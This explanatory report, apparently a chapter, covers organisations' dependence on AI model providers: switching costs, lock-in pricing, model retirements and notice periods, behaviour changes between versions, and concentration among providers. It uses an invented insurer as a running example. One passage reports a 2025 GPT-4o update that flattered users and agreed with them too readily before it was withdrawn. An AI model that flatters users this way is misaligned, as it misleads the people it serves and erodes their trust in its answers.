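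Dependence on a system is dangerous when an organization can tolerate only a short gap without it but would need a long time to replace it. This situation is common in banking. ECB Banking Supervision (2024) examined a register of 59,007 active outsourcing contracts, of which 10,427 were with external providers and supported critical functions. It found that a significant portion of critical contracts supported time-critical functions and were impossible to substitute or impossible to take back in house.

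For services that support critical or important functions, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to have exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. The plans must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move the service to another provider or bring it in house without disrupting its business. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old provider continues the service while the customer moves. This period must be "adequate" and consistent with the complexity of the service, but the act sets no number of days. For the invented insurer, 60 working days would be adequate for moving to another provider's model but far too short for going back to human handlers.

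## Switching costs and proprietary integrations

Another provider's model looks like the easiest substitute to obtain for the insurer's claims system, because several companies sell comparable models. The insurer's invented timetable allowed fifty working days for the move, most of them for adapting and retesting what the insurer has built around the old model. Connecting the new model takes very little of that time, since an engineer with the right software can change models by editing a single line of code. The adapting and retesting are a large part of the switching cost, the one-off cost in money, time and risk of moving from one system or provider to another.

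### What the insurer would have to rebuild

A change of provider can affect nine layers of the claims system, though part of each usually survives the move.

| Layer | What carries over | What the insurer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text of the instructions | Wording and examples that suited the old model |
| Tool definitions | The programs behind the tools | Descriptions in a different format, and checks on when the model uses each tool |
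| Embeddings and search index | The original documents | The whole index, if the embedding model changes |
| Fine-tuned model | The training examples | The training |
| Agent memory and state | Whatever the old provider lets customers export | Unfinished tasks, and notes that the new system cannot read |
| Access rules | The policy on who may see or pay what | Accounts, keys and permission settings |
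| Test history | Test claims and their correct outcomes | The scores that served as a baseline |
| Security approvals | Some of the paperwork | The review of the new supplier and its handling of data |
| Staff habits | Knowledge of claims | Knowledge of where the system tends to go wrong |

Prompts can be hard to transfer to a new model, even though they are plain text. By its third year, the insurer's prompt for water damage might be four pages long, with half of its sentences written to correct specific mistakes by the old model. If that model tended to underestimate the cost of drying out a house, the prompt may include an instruction to estimate generously. With a new model that doesn't have this tendency, the same instruction will lead the insurer to overpay.

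A tool definition describes a program that the model can call through the application, such as a search of the policy database. The program stays the same when the insurer switches models, but the insurer still has to check that the new model calls the search at the right moment and passes on the correct policy number.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. To find old claims that resemble a new one, the system searches its index for embeddings close to the new claim's. Each embedding model represents meaning differently, so embeddings from two models are not comparable, and the insurer would have to recompute the entire index if it changed embedding models. However, the model that estimates repair costs is usually separate. The insurer could replace it and keep the index, unless it bought both models from the same provider and is leaving that provider altogether.

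Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's own examples. It changes only that model's parameters, so the result cannot be transferred to another model. Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face*, a Romanian account of a VentureBeat article, reports that PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it. Accuracy improved, but not enough for everything the agent had to do. PayPal then decided to rely less on fine-tuning, because the work needs specialists and has to be repeated for every new model.

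Switching AI systems is harder when the old system holds memory and state for tasks that take longer than a day. An insurer's system, for example, may keep notes on a plumber's visits while a burst-pipe claim stays open for six weeks. When the insurer switches, thousands of such claims are half finished. It can either pay for both systems until the old one closes them, or transfer the notes and check that nothing is missing.

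Getting new security approvals and changing staff habits require little engineering but can be the slowest parts of a switch. The insurer's security team has to examine an unfamiliar supplier, and armed forces may have to certify the whole system again. Claims handlers who have learned to recheck all of the old model's estimates for flooded cellars must find out which of the new model's estimates need rechecking.

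In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kimberly Bloomston, head of product and technology at the software company 6sense, says the hardest things to move to another vendor are fine-tuned models, embeddings and their indexes, prompts fitted to one model's quirks, and evaluation history. Her company keeps all of these to a minimum.

Many organizations would struggle to draw up such a list. The security company Snyk examined 3,044 corporate environments and found that companies had, on average, about three times as many AI components as their lists of models suggested. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports that nearly half of the companies had no declared models in their code and used AI through other firms' services and packages. Snyk sells tools for finding such components, so it has an interest in reporting large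 numbers. But a company that counts only its models will leave out most of the layers in the table.

How hard it is to leave a provider also depends on how many layers of the system it owns. Some providers sell agent-building platforms that bundle the model with tools, memory and coordination. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey in which 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that two companies can buy equally good models and have very different amounts to rebuild if they switch.

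### Why the same request gets a different answer

Providers often accept requests in the same or a similar format, which makes it possible to switch models by changing one line. The shared format guarantees only that the new model can process the request. Its response depends on its training, and two models with different training will handle what an instruction leaves unspecified differently.

Suppose the insurer prompts its model to send "unusual" claims to a handler. The old model sends 3 percent of the 1,200 daily claims, or 36, and the new one sends 11 percent, or 132. Both results fit the prompt, because nobody defined "unusual". The twelve remaining handlers can settle only 240 claims a day, so the new model's referrals take up more than half of their time. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives IT Brew the example of a pricing agent that interprets its old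 prompt differently, cuts a price and sells 10,000 items before anyone notices. He warns that even two models from the same provider can differ in this way.

The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, adds to the difference. It passes instructions to the model, manages its tools and controls how it interacts with the application. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document storage company Box, says that developers often adapt an application to one model's behaviour, and that a replacement model may interpret instructions or use tools differently. Playtech also reports a test by a company called Runta in which the model Kimi K3 solved 63.3 percent of tasks in each of two harnesses, but the median cost of a solved task was $18.34 in one and $3.28 in the other. An organization that chose Kimi K3 for its published score could therefore pay more than five times as much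 as it expected.

Small models are especially sensitive to the choice of harness. Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, says small models' scores on tests for coding agents can vary by 20 to 40 points depending on which harness their makers optimized them for. Anyone who switches models to save money may therefore find that the cheapest replacement needs the most adaptation.

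Ordinary software checks tend to miss these problems. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* points out that changing the model, prompt or search method can alter speed, spending and failure rates without an obvious change in the code. Datadog sells monitoring tools, but the claim follows from how the systems work. A program may run without errors and still produce worse estimates, which the insurer will discover only by comparing them with correct ones.

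### What a provider can charge a customer who cannot easily leave

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) draws on two standard works on the economics of switching costs. Klemperer (1995) showed that switching costs give a supplier market power over its existing customers. Farrell and Shapiro (1988) described a cycle in which suppliers invest in new customers, typically through low prices, and recover the money from them once they are locked in.

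The size of the switching cost limits how much a supplier can recover. Suppose that the insurer's provider and its rivals all charge 1 million euros a year for equally good service, that moving would cost 600,000 euros once, and that the insurer plans three years ahead. The provider now raises its annual price by *x*. Ignoring discounting, the insurer does better to stay as long as

3 × (1,000,000 + x) ≤ 3 × 1,000,000 + 600,000

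x ≤ 200,000

The provider can therefore charge up to 200,000 euros a year more than its rivals without losing a customer that compares the costs correctly. In Emerson's terms, this amount measures in money how much resistance the provider could overcome. If a rival offered to pay 300,000 euros towards the move, the limit would fall to 100,000 euros a year. Discounting raises the limit, because the insurer would pay for the move now and save later. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, with prices due at the end of each year, the limit would be about 241,000 euros instead of 200,000. With a five-year horizon and no discounting or contribution from a rival, it would be 120,000 euros, because the insurer could spread the cost of moving over more years.

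The insurer need not lose by this over the whole relationship. If providers expect to collect an extra 600,000 euros from a customer once it is locked in, they should be willing to give up about as much to win it, so the customer is compensated in advance. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that early in this cycle, suppliers usually subsidize the use of their AI tools, so staff across an organization can afford to start using them, and the IT department must then maintain what they build.

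But this compensation covers only the switching costs that both sides foresaw. Leaving might have cost the insurer 50,000 euros on the day it signed its contract. The other 550,000 came later, as finance, the repair firms and the telephone staff began to use the system's output, and no provider offered a discount for that. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) draws on the economist Oliver Williamson to describe this problem. When one side has made an investment that is useful only in that relationship, the other side can demand better terms, which is known as hold-up. Klotz adds that established software companies are using AI to raise switching costs further, through personalization and closer integration with their customers' work.

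Providers have so far shown little sign of raising prices for captive customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at a price 20 percent below the model it replaced, according to Playtech. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that the average price of a token, the small piece of text by which providers charge, fell by 23.2 percent in August 2026 on a service run by the cloud company Vercel. That average partly reflects customers moving to cheaper models, which locked-in customers find hard to do. Published prices also offer some protection, because a provider that charges everyone the same cannot exploit its old customers without putting off new ones. However, large customers often negotiate privately.

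### Lock-in and the provider's conduct

A provider can also take advantage of a locked-in customer by giving it less for the same price, for example by putting less work into preventing harmful errors. In Burnat and Davidson's formal model of this possibility, a provider first decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer adopts the system if its openness meets a fixed minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs and there is evidence, a regulator can penalize the provider and the customer can recover part of its loss.

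In Burnat and Davidson's model, a switching cost of *s* reduces the fraction of a loss that the customer can recover from δ to δ/(1 + *s*), because the threat to leave is less credible. Monitoring costs money and pays off only through recovery, so a locked-in customer does less of it. With less monitoring there is less evidence and a penalty is less likely, so the provider does less to prevent harm. It still meets the minimum for openness exactly, so its documents look as good as before. Burnat and Davidson call this result proxy compliance.

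In their worked example, the probability of harm would be 0.6 if the provider did nothing.

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Customer's monitoring | Provider's mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Low lock-in | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Low lock-in and strong independent audits | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Reducing the switching cost from 9 to 1 cuts the probability of harm by about 27 percent. Removing it completely would lower the probability only to about 0.21 in the same model. Independent audits lower it much more because they produce evidence whether or not the customer is monitoring. In the last row, the customer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find. Switching costs therefore worsen the problem in this model but are not its main cause, which is also how Burnat and Davidson describe them.

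Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, and their model has only one provider and one round of decisions. Its most questionable assumption is that switching costs reduce what a customer can recover. This is plausible if recovery depends on threatening to leave, but an insurer with a good contract can claim compensation and stay. A customer that expects to keep a system for years might even watch it more closely, because any fault would harm the customer for longer. No one has yet tested the model's prediction, but Burnat and Davidson suggest doing so by studying companies before and after they change providers.

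### Weeks of work or a six-week half-life

Evidence on how hard it is to switch in practice seems contradictory. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the previous 12 months while keeping the application around it. Among these, 70 percent said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model, and 36 percent said it took more than a month. Only 13 percent said it took almost no effort. According to Playtech, the new model performed at least as well as the old one in 55 percent of cases. In the rest, performance fell, or the company had to rework part of the application or return to the old model.

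These figures may understate the difficulty, because a company that expected a very hard swap may not have tried one. They also combine upgrades to a newer version from the same provider with switches to a competitor's model, which usually take more work. VentureBeat publishes market research under its own brand and has less at stake in the results than a company selling a way to make swaps easier.

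Vercel's data give the opposite impression. Vercel sells a gateway that passes requests from customers' applications to many providers, and it publishes figures on the traffic. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, Vercel's report for November 2026 puts the half-life of a model at about six weeks. Use of a typical model peaks within a month of its release and then falls quickly. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* adds that within a month of a model's peak, three quarters of the teams that used it had moved to another. Of those that moved, four in five had gone to a newer version, and six in ten had changed to a different company's model.

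Clubic also cautions that these data cover only users of a product whose main attraction is easy switching, and that Vercel profits if people believe switching is normal. But the figures record what customers did, which makes them more reliable in one respect than questionnaire answers.

TechTarget's *The operational reality of enterprise AI* argues that the model is now the easiest part of a deployment and that projects stall because teams underestimate the work of connecting it to their own data. Stacklok and a Linux Foundation body surveyed 100 senior software engineers in July 2026. Ellison, writing on the news site Forkast, concludes from the results that the industry has settled on a standard for connecting models to other software, but that barriers inside organizations remain. Stacklok's platform manages such connections, so the company would benefit if buyers accepted this conclusion.

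All three accounts can be true because they concern different things. Suppose the insurer's programmers write code with whichever model is best that month and account for most of the traffic it sends through a gateway. They change models every six weeks, and each change takes an afternoon because a programmer reads the code before using it. The claims system changes models once a year, which takes seven weeks, mostly spent on the connections to the payment system and retesting estimates. The insurer would contribute to the rapid turnover Vercel reports, count among VentureBeat's 70 percent and agree with TechTarget about which parts of a change take the most work.

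Other details in the data fit this explanation. Teams that switched every six weeks on Vercel's gateway would have time for little else if every change took weeks of engineering. Teams also keep using older models after most of the traffic has moved elsewhere. TechRadar lists Claude Haiku 4.5, then a year old, among the most widely used paid models, with 20 percent of teams using it. Snyk likewise found that companies rely on established models for production work.

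Some customers who switch models stay with the same provider. When nine in ten teams reduced their use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in August, more of them moved to Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, than to any other, according to TechCentral.ie. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) compares the share of customers that AI models keep after five months, at most about 40 percent, with roughly 90 percent for ordinary software, a figure Tunguz assumes. The comparison also counts customers who move from one version to the next as lost, so it is weak evidence of how loyal they are to the provider. Customers can therefore leave individual models quickly and still stay with a provider for a long time.

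### Gateways, shared standards and tests

A gateway removes some of the switching cost. It gives the application a single connection, handles keys and billing for each provider, and can send different requests to different models. Adobe, for example, has a cheap model select the relevant information for one of its marketing agents before a larger model does the rest. But a gateway doesn't control how a new model will behave, and the application also comes to depend on the gateway's supplier.

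It is most useful to an organization that already runs a second model in parallel, and running two models adds complexity as well as expense. In a survey by Docker, which sells tools for running software, 48 percent of respondents named the complexity of managing many components as their biggest challenge in building agents, and 43 percent cited greater security exposure. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that the median large company runs three platforms for coordinating agents, partly to avoid lock-in. But three platforms protect a company from lock-in only if it can move the same work between them, because if each runs different applications, the company faces separate switching costs for each platform.

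The Model Context Protocol, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, is a shared standard for connecting models to tools, data and other software. An organization with four models and ten internal systems could need forty separate connectors without a standard, one for each pair, but only fourteen implementations of the protocol, one for each model and each system. The insurer could then change its model without rewriting the link to its policy database, though it would still have to test whether the new model uses the link sensibly.

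Adoption of the Model Context Protocol varies a great deal between industries. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) reports that nearly half of the software companies in a December 2025 survey of 300 senior technical leaders were using the protocol in production. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 3 percent, and 58 percent of respondents named security as an obstacle. Insurers and banks, which face strict rules on leaving a supplier, were therefore among the least likely to have the protocol's help in doing so. These figures are almost a year old, which is a long time for a new standard.

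An organization's own test set probably reduces the switching cost more than either of these, because it covers the model's behaviour. Bloomston says her company's bank of tests turns swapping a model "from a leap of faith into a regression test", a routine check that nothing has become worse. The set has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. For a model that is right about 95 percent of claims, a score on 200 test claims has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a new model that is two points worse could easily pass. With 2,000 claims the margin is about one point. Somebody who understands claims must decide the correct outcome of each one and revise it when the rules change.

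Another remedy is to build fewer things that depend on one model. Gualtieri recommends short, precise prompts and several simple agents in place of one complicated agent, since different models are more likely to treat a precise instruction alike. But customization often makes a system good. A fine-tuned model might estimate water damage better than any standard one, and an insurer that gives it up to make switching easier has to work with worse estimates every day. This is worth it only if the insurer is fairly likely to switch.

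Writing the software in-house does not remove the dependence either. Klotz argues that a company that builds its own applications with AI coding tools owns the code but still relies on an outside provider for the AI, which puts it somewhere between making and buying. Carlsson advises customers to avoid long contracts and to settle in advance how they will get their data, models and agents out. The insurer is in the best position to negotiate these terms before it signs, while providers are still competing for its business.

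### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch providers. A provider may require no more than two months' notice, and must then complete the transition within 30 days, or within seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

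The act defines these services as on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources, without mentioning AI models. It was written with cloud computing in mind, including software that customers rent over the internet. A language model that runs on the provider's machines and serves many customers appears to fit this definition, as does a cloud company's platform for building agents. An open-weight model running on the insurer's own computers does not, since no outside service is involved. Services largely custom-built for one customer are exempt from some of the duties, so it is debatable whether those duties apply to heavily adapted systems.

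Even where the act applies, it covers only some of the layers. The customer can take its own data and the data generated by its use of the service, which should include stored documents, records of past requests and much of an agent's memory. The provider can keep anything protected as its intellectual property or trade secrets, which almost certainly includes the model's parameters. The duty to help a customer achieve comparable results at its new supplier applies to basic computing infrastructure and not to finished software, so nobody has to make the insurer's prompts work on another model. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to let users move their data. Burnat and Davidson cite it as an example of how law can lower switching costs, but note that it is not designed for AI.

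The ban on charges covers what the provider bills for the move, but most of the switching cost is the customer's own work. If exit fees made up 50,000 euros of the insurer's 600,000-euro switching cost, abolishing them would lower the surcharge the provider could impose from 200,000 euros a year to about 183,000.

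## Model retirements, changed behaviour and withdrawn access

The insurer can put off leaving its provider for years, but it cannot keep the same version of a model that long. Providers retire old versions, often little more than a year after releasing them, and customers then have to switch to another version. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, according to *Model deprecations*, its page listing retirements.

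### From announcement to shutdown

Providers begin retiring a model by announcing the retirement, a step they call deprecation. They usually set a shutdown date, recommend a successor and email customers who use the model, which keeps running in the meantime. For example, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. It advises customers to compare the old and new models' answers, speed and cost on typical requests before switching.

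A vendor can change its recommended successor while customers are still testing it. OpenAI's list now gives GPT-6.1 Sol as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, but an earlier version, copied into the developer forum thread *Clarification needed*, gave GPT-5.5. A customer that started testing GPT-5.5 in the summer could still move to it, but would probably face another retirement sooner than one that moved to GPT-6.1 Sol.

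After the shutdown date, requests to a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail. Google now often sends requests for its retired models to newer ones. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, records that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro started going to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December 2026 and were billed at the newer model's prices. Failed requests would stop the insurer's claims work, and everyone would notice. Rerouting could keep the work going, but with a model whose estimates nobody at the company has checked.

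Some customers can keep using a model after its developer retires it. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's Claude models, and OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity after the normal shutdown. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers faces no shutdown date.

### How much notice customers get

The three providers make very different promises.

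| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, much less (such as two weeks) for previews | GPT-5: six months |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | Two weeks for previews, none stated for stable models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |

Six months' notice gives the insurer about 130 working days, enough to switch to any substitute in the hypothetical timetable, even a restored human department. Sixty calendar days' notice gives it about 42 working days, enough to move to the same provider's newer version but not to a competitor's model, which takes 50. Short notice therefore favours the provider's own successor, even if nobody intended this.

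A provider may also give less notice than its stated minimum. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its terms allow less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI does not say that either applies here. One customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

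Anthropic has shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model. In an older version of *Model Deprecations*, whose last entry dates from September 2024, it promised at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on sale under those terms, but customers got 76 days' notice before Anthropic retired it in October 2025. Anthropic has since given about 60 days in most cases. It still sets an earliest retirement date for each new model, usually a year after release, which helps customers plan.

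Google's retirement dates have moved in both directions. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a customer was preparing for Google to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026 and worried that the available successors were only previews. By the start of June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave 16 October as the earliest possible date, and still recommended a preview as the replacement. On 18 September Google announced that it would keep serving the model "until further notice". On 2 November it announced that rerouting would begin on 1 December, so any customer that had stopped preparing in September had four weeks to migrate. Meeting the June date would have meant migrating more than five months early.

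### Fixed versions and moving names

An application chooses a model by sending its name with each request. Some names refer to one fixed version and often include its release date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Others refer to whichever version the provider currently prefers. For example, Google's gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before each change. With a name like this, the insurer could get each improvement without changing its code, but its earlier test results would be out of date after each switch.

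Customers cannot always tell from a model's name whether the model behind it will change. In May 2025 Google redirected a preview name containing the date 25 March to a newer version. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price due to last until the end of December. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

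Even a fixed version can give worse answers if the provider has trouble running it. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described faults in its systems that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong kind of server. The model had not changed, so customers could not have detected the problem by comparing version names.

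### When the interface goes

An interface is the set of formats and functions through which an application uses a model. Providers retire interfaces separately from models, so an application can stop working even though its model is still available. On 6 May 2026, for example, Google announced a new format for its Interactions API and said it would remove the old one on 8 June. Google's older generateContent interface still works, but The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that new agent features will come only to the Interactions API.

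Changing models can also mean giving up a setting. Many applications set a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, and the insurer might keep it low so that the same claim gets nearly the same estimate each time. Anthropic's newer models don't let customers change the temperature, and the company advises them to guide the model through prompts instead. A customer moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to its recommended successor therefore has to find and test another way to keep answers consistent.

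OpenAI scheduled three of its tools to close on 30 November 2026: one for storing prompts, one for building agents and one for testing models. Customers who used the testing tool to compare GPT-5 with its successor would lose the tool 11 days before they lost GPT-5. OpenAI gave them almost six months' notice and recommended another product, but they would still have to replace the testing tool and the model at the same time.

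Customers with fine-tuned models are in a worse position. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions customers have fine-tuned from it. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to train new versions on it. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, and their owners will need another provider or an open-weight model to repeat the training.

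### Changes in behaviour between versions

The best-known measurements of how a model's behaviour changes come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

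Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that much of this was a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. For instance, the June version put formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail the test even when the code was sound. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but a customer's software that ran the model's output directly would still have stopped working.

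Providers can also miss such changes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

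Wang and colleagues found in *PromptBridge* (2025) that a prompt tuned for one model often performs substantially worse on a second model than a prompt tuned for that second model. A customer who tests a successor model only with the old prompt may therefore underestimate it.

Complaints from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In threads on OpenAI's forum, customers report a regression in voice agents that speak languages other than English, and ask the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a genuine behavioral replacement". Customers satisfied with a successor have little reason to post, so these threads cannot show how common regressions are. VentureBeat's survey, in which the new model did at least as well as the old one in 55 percent of swaps, gives a better idea, though it does not separate forced changes from voluntary ones.

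### Why a successor is hard to judge

Suppose the insurer tests its old model and the recommended successor on 200 claims. The old model gets 92 percent right and the new one 88 percent. At 1,200 claims a day, a real difference of four percentage points would mean 48 more wrong decisions every day. But with only 200 test claims, the difference might be due to chance.

If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to the next, would be

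√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 200) ≈ 0.030

The observed difference of 0.04 is about 1.3 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. The insurer would need about 880 cases per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size at that standard.

It can do better with a paired test, which gives both models the same claims and counts those that only one of them got right. Suppose the old model alone was right on 12 of the 200 claims and the new one alone on 4. The scores are still 92 and 88 percent, but the difference of 8 claims is now two standard errors (8/√16). If the models disagreed this often in general, about 390 claims would be enough. A paired test needs fewer cases when the two models make mostly the same mistakes, as two versions from one provider may well do.

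At the handlers' usual pace, one person would need 44 working days to decide the correct outcomes of 880 claims, slightly longer than a 60-day notice period. The insurer could use the outcomes in its files instead, but after three years most of them came from the old model, so a successor that corrected the old model's mistakes would score lower for doing so.

The test is even less informative about particular kinds of claim. If only 30 of the 200 test claims involve water damage, where mistakes are expensive, the insurer may have to choose a successor without knowing whether it handles those claims better or worse.

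### Withdrawals outside the schedule

Customers may also lose access to a model that the provider had no plan to retire. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was suspended soon afterwards, leaving customers without it for about 18 days. Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice did not protect them because it applies only to retirements. Anthropic now promises not to retire the model before 9 June 2027.

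Eighteen days include at least 12 working days. If the insurer had already handed all its claims to Fable 5, with no other model ready, its backlog would have reached 11,520 claims, more than twice what it can tolerate. Few customers can have been so exposed, because Fable 5 was new and most of them probably still had their previous model working. However, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on 15 June, so a customer that had chosen Fable 5 to replace it could not have gone back to it on Anthropic's own service for the rest of the suspension.

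Cursor, a program that helps developers write code, let its users choose among models from several companies. In August 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI business, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker. OpenAI's contract had a change-of-control clause, which applies when the other party changes owner, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end access to its models for this one customer. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, as the latest date the contract allowed.

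According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that the new owner would respect its terms, and cited Musk's admission in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with any future models in the meantime, so the 76 days covered only the models Cursor already had.

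Cursor's users were not parties to the contract, but they had several ways to adapt. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they could enter their own OpenAI key and pay OpenAI directly, which would work for chat and supervised agents but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. They could also install OpenAI's coding extension inside Cursor, or switch to another company's model and keep all of Cursor's features.

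Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor users' traffic, and he was still trying to negotiate a solution. Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Cursor could lose OpenAI without losing most of its business, largely because it already used other models. A similar product that sent 80 percent of its traffic to OpenAI would have had far more to replace in the same 76 days.

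### Who sets the date

Retirements are evidence that many customers can replace a model version. Anthropic issued eleven retirement notices between September 2024 and November 2026, and each required the remaining users of at least one model to switch. If most of them had been unable to switch, providers would probably have had to keep old models running far more often. But this evidence leaves out customers who abandoned an application because no successor worked well enough. It also includes many who stayed with the same provider, as with voluntary swaps.

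The same retirements also show that the provider has power over its customers in Emerson's sense, because it can make them do work they would rather put off. The insurer might want to keep its old model through the winter storms and test the successor in spring. If the provider shuts the old model down in January, the insurer has to test the successor when claims are at their highest and its handlers have the least time to help. The provider's timing causes this difficulty even if the successor works well.

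Customers sometimes win a delay. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), the company brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after first removing it, because some subscribers said they needed more time and preferred the model. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before removing it from ordinary chats in February 2026, and let business and education customers keep using it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. OpenAI responded to customers' objections but still decided how long the extension would last.

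Regular retirements can also make a customer less dependent on its provider. An insurer that has to retest its claims system every year will keep its test cases up to date and its staff in practice. Each time, it could also run a competitor's model on the same cases, with little extra work beyond connecting it. If it tests only the successor its provider recommends, each retirement will take about as much staff time without making it easier to switch providers.

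## Concentration among a few model providers

Even an insurer with short contracts and up-to-date tests can switch models only if another company supplies a suitable one. The number of independent alternatives therefore limits how substitutable its claims system can be. If only one company's model could handle water damage claims, the insurer couldn't leave it, however well it had prepared. With four such companies, it would have three alternatives, or fewer if one failure could stop several of them at once.

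### Brands and independent alternatives

Counting products overstates the number of model providers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that 651 models from 85 developers had appeared on OpenRouter, a gateway like Vercel's, by December 2025. Only ten of those developers made closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and that number had not grown since April. Different products may also contain the same model.

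Suppose the insurer buys its model directly from the developer, which runs it in one cloud company's data centres. The insurer has shortlisted four substitute products, and which of them would help depends on what goes wrong.

| Product on the shortlist | Developer raises its price | Developer withdraws the model | Cloud company has an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, bought through a second cloud company | No | No | Yes |
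| Claims software built on the same model, in the same cloud | No | No | No |
| A rival developer's model, in the same cloud | Yes | Yes | No |
| An open-weight model on the insurer's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four products help in each case, though which two varies. Buying the same model from another seller rarely avoids a price rise. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that five sources sold Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices, which suggests that Anthropic set them all.

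Rival developers can also depend on the same suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a literature review, points out that models that look separate may rely on one cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made the competing services ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. Ownership also overlaps. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's parent company sells its own models and owns part of Anthropic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

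A network or cloud failure stops work within minutes. A shortage of Nvidia's chips would not interrupt work at first, but it could leave most providers unable to take new customers for months. A provider can also run out of spare capacity without a general shortage. According to Taboga, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it could not meet demand.

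### Who has the customers

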